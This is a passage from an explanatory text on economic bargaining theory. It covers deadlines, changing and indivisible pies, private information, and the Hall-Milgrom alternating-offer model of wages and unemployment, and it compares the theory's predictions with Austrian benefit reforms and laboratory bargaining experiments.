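At ordinary interest rates, almost any real deadline is near enough to affect the outcome, and the right to make the last proposal matters far more than the curvature of the frontier. The model without a deadline is therefore a poor fit for a merger that must close before a tax break expires next year, however many offers the firms could exchange by then. A risk of breakdown makes distant deadlines matter less. If the talks in the third case also had a 1% chance of collapsing each week, leaving both parties with nothing, party 1 would get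 only about $50.17 with ten years to go.

When utility equals money and chance picks the proposer, a modeller can still use the ordinary Nash product, with the present value of what the parties would get after the deadline as the disagreement point. With a year to go, party 1's $40 is worth $38.05 today, and adding half of the remaining $61.95 gives the $69.02 in the table. If one party is sure to make the last offer, the modeller should solve the game backwards instead.

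### A sum that changes over time

The standard game also assumes that, apart from discounting, the parties face the same problem at every date. But the problem often changes. A product may be losing sales while two firms argue about how to share its profits, or the gain from hiring a worker may rise and fall with the business cycle. Economists commonly apply the Nash formula to whatever the parties could share at each date. Coles and Wright (1998), in *A Dynamic Equilibrium Model of Search, Bargaining, and Money*, call this a "myopic" Nash solution because it ignores how the terms would change if the parties waited. Coles and Wright describe the outcome of the actual bargaining game with a differential equation.

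When utility equals money, the equation has a simple meaning. Let v1 and v2 be what the parties would get by agreeing at a given date. With very short rounds, a moment's delay must cost both the same amount:

r1 v1 - dv1/dt = r2 v2 - dv2/dt.

The first term on each side is the interest a party loses by waiting. The second is the rate at which its prospective payoff changes, so a falling payoff increases the loss from delay. If the bargaining problem does not change over time, the second terms are zero and the equation gives the usual weights r2/(r1 + r2) and r1/(r1 + r2).

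Suppose party 1 discounts at 5% and party 2 at 10%, and the sum is $100 today. The sum falls continuously at 10% a year for five years and then stays constant. After five years, party 1 would get two thirds of what was left. Working backwards gives the following shares.

| Date of agreement | Sum to divide | Party 1's share in the game | Share under the myopic Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $100.00 | 61.1% | 66.7% |
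| After 2.5 years | $77.88 | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| After 5 years | $60.65 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

If they agree today, party 1 gets $61.11. Delay would cost it $3.06 a year in interest, and its prospective payoff is falling by $5.42 a year. Party 2 would lose $3.89 a year in interest, and its prospective payoff is falling by $4.58 a year. Each party therefore loses $8.47 a year by waiting. Party 1's patience helps it less than usual because much of this loss comes from the shrinking sum rather than interest.

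Adding the 10% decline to both discount rates corrects the formula only if the decline goes on forever. It would give party 1 a share of 20/35, or 57.1%, but the parties know that the decline will stop, and the resulting change in party 1's prospects affects today's agreement.

In *Bargaining in a non-stationary environment*, Coles and Muthoo (2003) find that the alternating-offer version generally has many equilibria when rounds take time, but only one in the limit. They require each date's frontier to be concave and to move smoothly, and the possible payoffs to shrink and eventually vanish. A sum that may suddenly double next month therefore needs separate treatment, because the parties might prefer to wait for it.

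Coles and Muthoo also give conditions under which Nash's formula, applied to the problem at the start of the talks, still gives the right answer. For example, if utility equals money and both parties discount at the same rate, the equation shows that an equal split makes them lose equally from delay at every date, whatever happens to the sum. The formula can give the wrong answer when the parties differ in patience or in their utilities, or when one party's income during the dispute will change, a case that Coles and Muthoo also cover.

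In some markets the error affects more than the division. When Coles and Wright put the game into a model of an economy with money, the model could produce endless cycles that never occur under the myopic solution.

### Offers that name only a price

In Rubinstein's game, a proposer can offer any agreement on the frontier, which in a trade of goods means naming both a quantity and a total payment. But sometimes one side names a price per unit and the other decides how much to trade, as when a union sets a wage and the firm chooses how many workers to hire. Yildiz, in *Walrasian Bargaining*, changes the alternating-offer game in this way. Under his conditions, the outcome approaches the competitive equilibrium as rounds get shorter. At the competitive price, the amount one party wants to sell equals the amount the other wants to buy when both take the price as given.

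In one of his examples, put into dollars, a seller has one tonne of a good and a buyer has none. Each values y tonnes at $100 times the square root of y, so the efficient trade is half a tonne, which creates a gain of $41.42.

| | Buyer pays for half a tonne | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers name price and quantity, equal patience | $50.00 | $20.71 | $20.71 |
| Offers name only a price | $35.36 | $6.07 | $35.36 |

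Naming only a price limits what a proposer can ask for. If the seller asks for a high price, the buyer responds by buying less, so the seller can't combine a high price with a large sale. Likewise, the buyer can't combine a low price with a large purchase. As rounds get shorter, each party becomes almost indifferent between accepting the other's price and having its own accepted a moment later. In this example, that can happen only near the competitive price. Relative patience also stops mattering in the limit, so a weight based on discount rates would be wrong.

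Dávila and Eeckhout (2008), in *Competitive bargaining equilibrium*, show that almost no economy satisfies all of Yildiz's conditions. In general, at least one equilibrium remains inefficient however short the rounds are. In their example, two people own one unit of each of two goods between them, and each person's utility is the square root of the product of the amounts they consume. Person A starts with 0.9 of the first good and 0.3 of the second. The competitive outcome gives A 0.6 of each good, so A's utility is 0.60 and the other person's is 0.40.

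In another equilibrium, A ends up with 0.75 of one good and 0.5625 of the other, and the utilities are 0.65 and 0.33. Both could do better by trading different quantities, but neither can propose such a trade, because whoever accepts a price also chooses how much to exchange at it.

The problem disappears if a proposer can also name a maximum quantity, as sellers do with limit orders for shares. Dávila and Eeckhout prove that every stationary equilibrium then approaches a competitive outcome for any economy with smooth, well-behaved preferences. If there is only one competitive outcome and the utilities meet one further condition, non-stationary equilibria approach it too.

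The prediction therefore depends on who chooses the quantity. If the parties negotiate price and quantity together, the usual Nash product applies. If the same party always chooses the quantity, as the retailer did in the earlier example of wholesale prices, the modeller can work out the payoffs from each price and apply the Nash product to those. If whoever accepts the price chooses the quantity, and the proposer can cap it, the competitive outcome is the better prediction.

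### Private information

In all these games, a proposer knows exactly what the other party will accept. A proposer who doesn't know this may do better by making an offer that the other party will probably refuse.

Suppose a seller who has no use for a painting faces a buyer who values it at either $100 or $40, with equal chances, and only the buyer knows which. For simplicity, let the seller make all the offers, with a discount factor of 0.9. The seller does better by asking for $46 first and then $40 if the buyer refuses, which brings in 0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 40 = $41 on average, than by asking for $40 and selling at once. The $100 buyer accepts $46, since a gain of $54 now is worth as much as a gain of $60 in the next round. The $40 buyer refuses and gets the painting a round later. Both sides would have gained from trading at once, but the seller has no better way to find out which buyer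 is present.

With very short rounds, this delay would last only a moment. Longer delays can occur if a party is allowed to wait before replying, because a low-value buyer can prove that its value is low by waiting longer than a high-value buyer would find worthwhile.

If the informed party also makes offers, its offers can reveal what it knows, and the number of equilibria grows. Suppose the buyer unexpectedly offers $20. The seller might conclude that the buyer values the painting at $40, or might suspect that the buyer values it at $100 and is bluffing. Subgame perfection doesn't determine what the seller should believe after an unexpected offer, and different beliefs support different prices.

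Shared uncertainty doesn't cause this problem. If neither side knows whether the painting is genuine, they can bargain over its expected value, or its expected utility if they care about risk. The limit result is suspect when one side knows something relevant to the deal that the other doesn't, especially if strikes, lawsuits or failed sales are common. The Nash product predicts immediate agreement whenever there is something to gain, so it can't explain how often disputes occur or how long they last. To explain those, the modeller has to specify what each side knows and solve a game with private information.

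Agreement can be delayed even when no one has private information. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect equilibria in a negotiation model*, let the parties choose their actions during each period of disagreement, as a union might decide each week whether to strike. If the parties are patient enough, such a game can have many equilibria, some with delay. But for some payoffs from those actions, the game still has a single equilibrium, with immediate agreement.

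### Goods that cannot be divided

Nash made the set of reachable utility pairs convex by allowing lotteries. The parties don't need lotteries when they divide money and the frontier is already concave. With an indivisible good and no side payments, the solution may be a lottery. If two people both want one painting and get nothing if they disagree, the symmetric Nash solution is to toss a coin for it.

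In *Rational Bargaining*, Philipp Peitler objects to this. He argues that a group, or an arbitrator who decides for it, should treat risk as a rational individual does. A rational individual values a coin toss at the average of its two outcomes, so the toss can't be better than both of them. But the Nash solution selects the toss over giving the painting to either person outright.

Peitler instead rescales each party's utility so that disagreement is 0 and that party's best possible outcome is 1, then maximises the sum. For the painting, every option has a sum of 1, so a coin toss is an acceptable way to break the tie but no better than the other options. The two methods differ more when the options aren't symmetric. Suppose two partners must choose one site for a shop, and will open no shop if they disagree.

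| Choice | Utility to partner 1 | Utility to partner 2 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 1 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.300 |
| Site B | 0.2 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.200 |
| Lottery: 59% A, 41% B | 0.67 | 0.59 | 1.26 | 0.394 |

Peitler's rule chooses site A, while the Nash solution is the lottery.

People usually defend the lottery as fair. Peitler replies that if people value a public coin toss for its own sake, the utilities should include that value. He adds that the case for a secret one is much weaker. He also cites the American Arbitration Association's report that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in more than 94.5% of cases.

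This is a stronger objection to using the Nash solution as a rule for arbitrators than as a prediction, because two bargainers need not have a common preference that satisfies the axioms of individual choice. Partner 2 prefers the lottery to site A and can refuse site A to get the lottery. If the partners can offer each other binding lotteries, the alternating-offer game leads to the Nash lottery in the limit, by the same argument as for any other frontier.

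The Nash prediction fails if two partners choosing between site A and site B can't use lotteries. When rounds are very short, there is one equilibrium in which they always choose A and another in which they always choose B, because each partner accepts its less preferred site if it expects nothing better from waiting. The indivisible choice of site has the same effect as a very large smallest unit of money. Before relying on the Nash solution, a modeller should therefore check whether the parties could carry out a lottery, or could make one unnecessary by paying each other or taking turns.

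## A worked application: wages and unemployment

In the standard economic model of unemployment, the Nash solution sets wages, and the disagreement point affects how much hiring falls in a recession. If the disagreement point is a return to job search, wages fall almost as much as productivity and firms keep hiring. If it is continued negotiation, wages fall less and unemployment rises more.

### Where the bargain enters the model

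In Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides's 1994 search model, a firm pays to keep a vacancy open and has some chance each day of meeting a suitable worker. Once they meet, they have a gain to divide, because otherwise both would have to keep searching.

Hall and Milgrom (2007) fit this model to the US economy in the draft of *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2008. They measure everything in days of a worker's output. The bargain depends on four present values:

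- P is what the worker will produce in the job, 636 days' output on average.
- W is what the firm will pay the worker over the same period.
- U is the value of being unemployed, including the chance of finding other jobs.
- V is the value of the rest of the worker's career after this job ends.

A worker who takes the job gets W + V, and one who keeps searching gets U. The lowest wage the worker will accept is therefore U - V, or 616 days' output. The firm gains P - W from hiring. It gets nothing if the worker leaves, because firms open vacancies until another vacancy would make no profit. The two sides therefore have P - (U - V), or 20 days' output, to divide.

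The standard model takes (U, 0) as the disagreement point. If the worker's bargaining weight is a, the wage is

W = aP + (1 - a)(U - V).

Under the split-the-difference rule, a weight of 0.54 gives a W of 627, so the worker gains 11 days' output and the firm gains 9.

The firm's gain of 9 days' output must cover the cost of recruiting. When the gain shrinks, firms open fewer vacancies and unemployed people take longer to find work. In Hall and Milgrom's calibration, an unemployed person's daily chance of finding a job is proportional to the firm's gain. The gain is small compared with the wage, so hiring depends heavily on how closely wages follow productivity. The table gives the approximate long-run effects when P falls by 1%, a drop of 6.4 days' output.

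| Part of the fall that wages absorb | Firm's gain, in days' output | Daily chance of finding a job | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 9.0 | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| 93% | 8.6 | 2.3% | 5.8% |
| 69% | 7.0 | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| None of it | 2.6 | 0.7% | 16.6% |

### The Shimer puzzle

In 2005 Robert Shimer showed that unemployment hardly moves with productivity in the standard model. This is because a worker's alternative to one job is mostly another job. When productivity falls everywhere, other firms pay less too, so U - V falls with P. In Hall and Milgrom's version of the model, U - V falls by 84 cents for every dollar that P falls, so the wage falls by 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.84, or about 93 cents, and the firm's gain barely changes.

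Actual unemployment varies much more. Between 1948 and 2007, the US unemployment rate had a standard deviation of 1.50 percentage points. Hall and Milgrom estimate that the part related to productivity had a standard deviation of 0.68 points, while the standard model produces only about 0.17. Even a model that reproduced the 0.68 would explain only about a fifth of the variance of unemployment, because most of the movement in unemployment has no clear relation to productivity.

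Marcus Hagedorn and Iourii Manovskii proposed a solution that keeps the standard wage rule but assumes that being out of work is almost as good as working and that workers have little bargaining power. In Hall and Milgrom's version of their model, a day out of work is worth 0.93 of a day's output and the worker's bargaining weight is 0.19. This produces the right volatility, but it requires working hours to respond to pay with an elasticity of 2.6, while studies of labour supply suggest about 1.

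### Replacing the threat to leave with the threat to wait

Hall and Milgrom change only the bargaining in the model. A worker who has found a suitable job would lose 11 days' output by going back to searching, and the firm would lose 9, so neither can credibly threaten to leave. Like any outside option that its holder would not take, returning to search should not directly affect the split. Each side can, however, credibly refuse an offer and make a counteroffer the next day.

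During a day of delay, the worker gets z, worth 0.71 of a day's output. This includes unemployment benefit, at about a quarter of normal pay, and the value of free time. The firm bears a cost gamma of 0.27 of a day's output (0.23 in one passage of the draft). Each day, the job also has a probability lambda of 0.0055 of disappearing, in which case the worker gets U and the firm gets nothing.

Let W be the wage the firm offers and W' the wage the worker would ask for. If productivity is constant and r is the daily interest rate, the indifference conditions are

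W + V = lambda U + (1 - lambda)[z + (W' + V)/(1 + r)]

P - W' = (1 - lambda)[-gamma + (P - W)/(1 + r)].

In the first equation, the worker compares accepting today with waiting, in which case either the job disappears or the worker gets z for a day and then the higher wage W'. The second equation makes the firm indifferent between paying W' now and waiting a day to pay W. The two equations replace the standard wage rule. In the full model, both sides also allow for possible changes in productivity while they wait, as Coles and Wright recommend.

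The two wages are nearly equal because a day is short. Their average is close to

W = 1/2 [P - V + (lambda U + z + gamma)/(lambda + r)].

This is the Nash solution with equal weights for talks with both delay and a risk of breakdown. The disagreement payoffs are what the two sides get if they refuse every offer until the job disappears, which is (z + lambda U)/(lambda + r) for the worker and -gamma/(lambda + r) for the firm.

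With Hall and Milgrom's numbers, the worker's disagreement payoff is about 46 days' output below U and the firm's is about 47 below zero. Measured from those payoffs, the two sides have 20 + 46 + 47 = 113 days' output to divide, or about 56.5 each. The worker ends up 10 or 11 days' output better off than in unemployment, and the firm gains 9 or 10. Holding out until the job disappeared would be worse for either side than leaving, but holding out for one more day is better than leaving, which is enough to make a bad offer worth refusing.

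### How much unemployment still matters

Converting the present values into daily amounts makes the influence of unemployment easier to see. Let s be the daily chance that an existing job ends, which is 0.0014. In the long run, the daily wage is then approximately

w = 1/2 (daily output) + 1/2 [k (daily value of unemployment) + (1 - k)(z + gamma)],

where k = (lambda - s)/(lambda + r). The daily value of unemployment is 0.97 of a day's output, because it includes the chance of finding a job as well as z. In the standard model with equal weights, k is 1. In Hall and Milgrom's calibration it is 0.72, so the weight of unemployment in the wage falls from 0.50 to 0.36. The rest goes to z + gamma, which does not change over the business cycle.

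| Daily chance that the job disappears during the talks | Average wait, in working days | Weight of unemployment in the wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 714 | 0 |
| 0.55% | 182 | 0.36 |
| 2% | 50 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the job is no more likely to disappear during the talks than after the worker has started. A better job market then helps the worker equally whether she accepts or holds out, so it doesn't affect the wage. In the last row, a refusal sends the worker straight back to unemployment and leaves the firm with nothing. These are the threat points in the standard model. Whoever makes the only offer then takes the whole gain, but the average of the worker's offer and the firm's offer is the standard wage with equal weights.

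Unemployment has even less influence in a recession because recessions are temporary, and the labour market might have recovered by the time the job disappeared. In the calibrated model, a one-dollar fall in P reduces U - V by 88 cents. That reduction would lower the wage by 44 cents under the standard rule with equal weights, but by only 19 cents in the delay model. The next table compares the three models. Its last column gives the standard deviation of unemployment due to productivity, in percentage points.

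| Model | Direct fall in the wage when P falls by $1 | Further fall through the value of unemployment and later jobs | Total | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $0.54 | $0.39 | $0.93 | 0.17 |
| Hagedorn and Manovskii's version | $0.19 | $0.52 | $0.71 | 0.68 |
| Delay | $0.50 | $0.19 | $0.69 | 0.68 |

Hall and Milgrom chose lambda to produce the 0.68 in the last row, so that figure is not independent evidence for the delay model. They also chose gamma to make average unemployment 5.5%. The exercise shows that the model can match the data with a value of time out of work that fits the research on labour supply.

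Hall and Milgrom also compare the models with evidence on pay that they did not use to set lambda. Pissarides surveyed studies of newly hired workers and found that their wages fall by about 3% when the unemployment rate rises by one percentage point. The standard model implies a fall of 11%, while the delay model and Hagedorn and Manovskii's version both imply 2.5%. This evidence favours some form of wage stickiness but can't distinguish between the two explanations. The comparison requires an assumption about how pay changes during a job, because the model determines only the total value of the wages.

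The delay model is sensitive to the cost of recruiting. Hall and Milgrom put the cost of keeping a vacancy open at 0.43 of a day's pay per day. At that cost, unemployment rises 20% when P falls 1%. Doubling the cost reduces the rise to 11.5%. In Hagedorn and Manovskii's version, doubling it reduces the rise only from 19.1% to 17.4%.

### Evidence from unemployment benefits in Austria

Changes in unemployment benefits provide a more direct test of the disagreement point. If the alternative to agreement is unemployment, higher benefits should raise wages, even for people who already have jobs. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues tested this in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (2020), using Austrian reforms from 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001. Each reform raised benefits for people in some earnings ranges and left them unchanged for others. The 1985 reform raised the maximum benefit by 29%.

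Austria suits the test because workers who quit can claim benefits after four weeks. In the United States, people who quit are generally ineligible, so higher benefits would do little for a worker who threatened to quit.

The prediction from standard Nash bargaining starts from the wage rule

w = ap + (1 - a)[tau b + (1 - tau)w'],

where p is daily output, b is the benefit and w' is the wage in the worker's next job. Tau is the share of time after leaving the job that the worker would spend on benefits. From Austrian records, Jäger and colleagues put it at 0.104. They set the worker's weight a at 0.1 because studies of individual firms find that wages rise by about 10 cents when output per worker rises by a dollar.

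An extra dollar of benefits then raises the wage directly by 0.9 × 0.104, or about 9 cents. It also raises the wage the worker could negotiate in the next job, which makes leaving the current one more attractive. This adds 39 cents, for a total of 48. Some people spend time out of work without receiving benefits. Allowing for this weakens the second effect and reduces the prediction to 24 cents.

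Jäger and colleagues compared the wage growth of workers whose potential benefits rose with that of workers whose benefits did not. Their preferred estimates of the wage response are -0.7 cents per extra dollar of benefits after one year and -1.4 cents after two. Both margins of error rule out a rise of more than about 3.3 cents. The response was also close to zero among workers likely to spend a long time on benefits after losing a job, for whom the standard model predicts a rise of more than 60 cents.

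The gap depends on the bargaining weight. With equal weights, as many macroeconomic models assume, the prediction is about 9 cents, which is still too high, but much less so than 48 cents. With the weight of 0.19 from Hagedorn and Manovskii's version, it is about 31 cents, or 19 cents after allowing for time without benefits. The Austrian results therefore count particularly against their version, in which wages depend heavily on what workers could get by leaving.

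A bargaining weight close to 1 for the worker would make the standard rule fit the benefit results, because workers would get nearly all the output regardless of their alternative to the job. But wages would also rise almost a dollar for every extra dollar of output per worker, about ten times as much as studies of firms find.

### What else could explain the Austrian results

Jäger and colleagues name the alternating-offer model as a promising explanation, because in that model unemployment matters only if the talks break down. How well it fits depends on whether workers receive benefits during the dispute. An employed worker arguing with her employer usually does not. With Hall and Milgrom's values for lambda and s, and the Austrian value for tau, the long-run formula predicts that her wage would rise by 5 or 6 cents per dollar of benefits, a little above the estimated range. If a dispute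 made her job no more likely to disappear than usual, the predicted rise would be zero.

Higher benefits make it easier for a job-seeker to hold out if she still receives them while bargaining. Hall and Milgrom assume that she gets the same z while bargaining as while searching, and the formula then predicts that her wage would rise by about 26 cents for each extra dollar of benefits. In a delay model, wages can therefore be insensitive to the job market and still respond to benefits. A modeller who uses one to predict the effect of a benefit reform needs to know who receives the benefit during the talks.

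The Austrian data can't settle the question for new hires. Most estimates for people hired after a spell on benefits are negative, but their standard errors run from 14 to 23 cents, so some are compatible with a response as large as 26 cents. Unemployment can also affect these workers' pay in other ways, for example if they lose skills or if employers are wary of people who have been out of work for a long time.

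Hall and Milgrom's calibration has a harder time explaining the other part of the evidence, that wages respond little to a firm's output. Its equal weights give the worker 50 cents of each extra dollar of output from the job, compared with 10 cents in the studies of firms. An alternating-offer model could match the lower figure with unequal weights, but the modeller would have to justify them, for instance by showing that firms are more patient or make most of the offers.

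Models in which employed workers search for other jobs provide another explanation. Once a worker has received a good offer from a rival firm, that offer replaces unemployment as her alternative, so benefits no longer affect her wage. But the wages of workers without such offers, including those hired from unemployment, should still respond to benefits. Jäger and colleagues point out that models in which firms post wages instead of bargaining can also predict large responses, because higher benefits force the lowest-paying firms to raise wages and their competitors may follow.

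Austrian institutions may also play a part. Collective agreements cover about 95% of workers and set minimum rates for each industry and occupation. Yet average pay in manufacturing was more than 20% above these minimums, which left room for firms and workers to negotiate. Jäger and colleagues also checked whether wages rose across a firm when many of its workers became eligible for higher benefits, and again found much smaller effects than the standard model predicts. Wage stickiness is also a weak explanation, because employers usually resist cutting pay, and the reforms should have raised pay.

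### Objections to the delay model

In the delay model, the firm would bear the cost gamma only if the worker refused its first offer and the firm then refused the worker's counteroffer. Neither refusal happens in equilibrium, so we can't infer the size of gamma from records of successful negotiations. But gamma still matters a good deal in the model. Without it, the wage would be lower and firms would hire so much that average unemployment would be too low.

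Hall and Milgrom accept that gamma matters only "two steps off the equilibrium path". In Rubinstein's original game, too, the possibility of delay determines the split although no delay occurs. Hall and Milgrom compare hiring with the talks between General Motors and its union, in which both sides care about the cost of a strike even when there isn't one. They also argue that gamma is a reasonable size, at about $43 for a worker who produces $160 a day. A firm that expected no delay would already have bought the worker's equipment, and Hagedorn and Manovskii's estimate of the cost of leaving such equipment idle is nearly twice gamma.

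The value of lambda is harder to defend. It implies an average wait of 182 working days, more than eight months, before the job disappears. If the job had a 2% chance of disappearing each day, the average wait would be 50 working days and unemployment would regain most of its usual influence on the wage. Hall and Milgrom say they know only that lambda should be no lower than the rate at which existing jobs end, and they believe a job is more likely to disappear during the talks than afterwards. Hall and Milgrom (2005) wrote in their abstract that conditions in the outside labour market "may be irrelevant" to the bargain, but by 2007 they claimed only that such conditions may have limited influence.

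Clerc (2018) argues that alternating offers make wages only slightly sticky. Models with alternating offers reproduce the volatility of US unemployment only if workers receive a very high share of output and firms face large additional hiring costs. In Hall and Milgrom's calibration, workers receive almost 99% of what they produce, which leaves the firm's gain so small that even a modest change in it has a large effect on hiring.

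It is also unclear how many workers bargain at all. *Wage Formation between Newly Hired Workers and Employers* (Hall and Krueger, 2008) reports survey evidence that some workers bargain before accepting a job and others do not. A worker who accepts the first offer could still be in an alternating-offer game, since workers accept the first offer in equilibrium. But a firm that can commit to ignoring counteroffers would pay only U - V, and the wage would then follow the job market closely. Hall and Milgrom think firms would find such a commitment difficult, because a firm that received a reasonable counteroffer would rather accept it than lose the worker.

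Competing offers could also undermine the model. If two employers bid openly for the same worker, they would push her wage up to the full value of her output. Hall and Milgrom reply that such auctions are rare because an employer usually can't verify a rival's bid. Without an auction, the worker can only leave one employer and start bargaining with the other. She would then get the same wage a day later, so the first employer can ignore the threat. Hall and Milgrom argue similarly that two applicants for one job wouldn't accept less than the bargained wage. The losing applicant could still bargain for another job at the same firm, because the firm can create one at no cost beyond recruiting.

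### From wages to layoffs

Alternating offers are one of several solutions to the Shimer puzzle. The abstract of a survey by Lars Ljungqvist and Thomas Sargent, quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), lists them alongside sticky wages, fixed matching costs and a higher value of leisure. A model's ability to produce volatile unemployment is therefore weak evidence for any one account of bargaining. In 2016, Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Mathias Trabandt tested alternating offers against a wider set of facts. They found that a large macroeconomic model matched the economy's responses to shocks better with alternating offers than with Nash bargaining or conventional sticky wages.

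Hall and Milgrom assume that jobs end at a constant rate, so bargaining affects unemployment only through hiring. In *Inefficient unemployment and bargaining friction* (2026), Yuen also considers layoffs and shows that alternating offers can lead firms and workers to end jobs that are still worth keeping.

Suppose that keeping a job gives the firm and the worker together 4 days' output more than ending it. A long dispute would leave the firm 10 days' output worse off than ending the job would, and the worker 2 days' output worse off. Keeping the job without a dispute is therefore worth 16 days' output more to them together than a long dispute. If they split this equally, each gets 8, which leaves the worker 6 better off than if the job ended, but the firm 2 worse off. The firm would therefore rather lay the worker off, although a lower wage could make both better off than ending the job.

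Inefficient layoffs can't happen under the standard rule, because each side gets at least what it would get by leaving. They also can't happen in an alternating-offer game in which the firm can threaten to leave during the talks, because the firm's outside option would limit the wage and the job would survive. Inefficient layoffs therefore depend on whether the parties can respond to each other before the job ends, as well as on how much they lose from delay.

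Blanco, Drenik and colleagues, citing 2025 research by Davis and Krolikowski, note that many layoffs happen without the wage talks that could have prevented them. Models in which firms and workers always find a mutually acceptable wage, whether they use the Nash product or offers and counteroffers, can't explain these layoffs. Hall and Milgrom's model could still describe how firms set pay for new hires, but this evidence makes it risky to assume that the same firms and workers will bargain again when business gets worse.

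## Testing the predicted divisions in the laboratory and the field

The Austrian benefit reforms made it possible to test one input of the Nash product, the disagreement point, using only wages. In a laboratory, an experimenter can also set the discount factors and record every offer and refusal. These records can be used to test three predictions of the alternating-offer game. The parties should agree on the first offer. If they are equally patient, the first proposer should get a little more than the other party, and this advantage should shrink as both become more patient. If they are not equally patient, the shares should depend on their relative discount factors.

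The theory predicts an equal split between equally patient people, but habit could also produce one, as in the outside-option experiment by Binmore and colleagues. A more informative test therefore needs discount factors or deadlines that make the predicted division clearly unequal. Most experimenters imitate impatience by shrinking the sum to be divided (the "pie") after each refusal. For example, a $10 pie might be worth $6 to one player and $4 to the other in the second round. Losses this large make the predictions easy to tell apart, but they also put the game far from the limit in which it gives the Nash solution.

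### Games with two or three rounds

The debate began in 1982 with a one-round game run by Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze. One person proposed a division, and if the other refused, both got nothing. In theory, the proposer should offer almost nothing. The average offer was 37%, according to Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics*, and 7 of the 21 proposers offered half. When the subjects played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

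In *Testing non-cooperative bargaining theory*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1985) studied a two-round game. If a $1 pie shrinks to 25 cents after a refusal in such a game, working backwards from the last round gives a first offer of 25 cents. They rejected the hypothesis that people simply split the pie equally, and concluded that their subjects played as "gamesmen". According to Zwick and Mak in *Gaming with Fairness*, they later argued that people choose an equal split when a problem is new to them and give it up as they learn where their advantages lie.

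Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel (1986), in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, got the same result with two rounds and then tried longer games. The first players kept offering the second players an amount equal to the whole second-round pie. The theory predicts this offer in a two-round game but a smaller one in longer games, because a second player who refused would then have to leave some of the second-round pie to the first.

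Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, varied both the number of rounds and the discount factors. Heggedal and McKay (2024), in *Supplementary information for Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, report a repeat of three of these treatments, with 50 subjects and 250 games in each. The first player's discount factor was always 0.6. If the second player's is 0.4 and there are two rounds, the second player can take the whole pie in the last round, which is worth 40 of the original 100 points. If there are three rounds, the second player must leave the first player 60 points in the second round and keeps 40, which are worth 16 at the start.

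| Rounds | Second player's discount factor | Predicted first offer | Average offer in Ochs and Roth's tenth game | Average offer in Heggedal and McKay's games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 16 | 43.9 | 43.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 40 | 47.8 | 42.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 60 | 49.9 | 45.4 |

The predictions range over 44 points, but the averages range over only 6 points in the original experiment and 3 in the repeat. An experimenter who had run only the middle row of the repeat would have thought the theory very accurate. Neelin and colleagues' rule, which would give offers of 40, 40 and 60, does well in the first two rows of the repeat but fails in the third, where the first player should get just 40 points but kept more than half on average. Ochs and Roth also found that going first was an advantage, whether or not the theory predicted it.

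### Refusals that cost the refuser money

The theory predicts no refusals in these games, but second players in the repeat refused between 12% and 23% of first offers. Many then made counter-offers that, because the pie had shrunk, would have given them less than they had just turned down. This happened after 31 of the 32 refusals in the three-round treatment, and after 23 of 30 and 28 of 57 in the two-round treatments.

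Some of this follows from the discount factor. At 0.4, the whole second-round pie is worth only 40 of the original points, so anyone who refuses more than that is bound to lose by it. But the refusers asked for less than the whole pie. In the three-round treatment they asked for 63 points on average, worth about 25 of the original points.

Ochs and Roth concluded that their subjects' utilities were not the same as their money payoffs, and found a similar pattern when they reanalysed earlier experiments. This makes the failed predictions harder to interpret, because they assume both that people work out the equilibrium and that they care only about their own money, and the experiments test both assumptions at once. If a subject would rather lose 15 points than accept an insulting offer, the experimenter has used the wrong frontier to calculate the prediction.

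Having people bargain with a computer helps separate the assumption that players reason backward from the assumption that they care only about their own money. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (2002), Johnson, Camerer and colleagues had people divide $5 in a three-round game. The theory predicted a first offer of $1.25, but first players offered $2.11 on average, much closer to half. Subjects who knew they were playing against a computer offered only a little less, although they had no reason to treat it fairly. The experimenters also tracked which information subjects looked up on the screen, and found that they looked only a short way ahead instead of reasoning back from the last round. With training, subjects quickly learned to reason backward. When trained subjects bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. Much of the original gap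 therefore came from a failure to look ahead. Trained players may also have had good reason to offer more than $1.25 to people who might refuse it.

### Games without a deadline

Rubinstein's own game has no last round to reason back from. Eythan Weg, Amnon Rapoport and Dan Felsenthal tested it in 1990 with a pie of 60 Israeli shekels. The table gives the discount factors they used and the prediction for each pair.

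| First player's discount factor | Second player's discount factor | Predicted share of the first player |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 91% |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 18% |

According to Zwick and Mak, the final offers were in exactly the reverse of the predicted order, with the first player getting the largest share when the theory predicted the smallest. A model in which both players end up with the same amount of money did much better, and it can also explain the reversal. If players with discount factors of 0.50 and 0.90 reach the second round, each point is worth less to the first player, who needs 64% of the points to get the same money as the other. Zwick, Rapoport and Howard found similar behaviour in 1992 when they replaced the shrinking pie with a chance of breakdown. That design can't test relative patience, though, because a breakdown ends the game for both players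 at once.

Fixed costs led to very different behaviour. Rapoport, Weg and Felsenthal had subjects divide 30 shekels when each refusal cost one player 0.1 shekels and the other 2.5. In theory, the low-cost player gets everything, or nearly everything if the other player proposes first. With experience, low-cost players got about what the theory predicts, and many of their opponents accepted extremely unequal divisions.

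Zwick and Mak attribute the contrast to what the weaker player can do about an unequal offer. When the pie shrinks by a percentage, a player who keeps refusing drives both payoffs towards zero, which brings them closer together. With the fixed costs, ten refusals would cost the stronger player 1 shekel and the weaker player 25, which increases the inequality.

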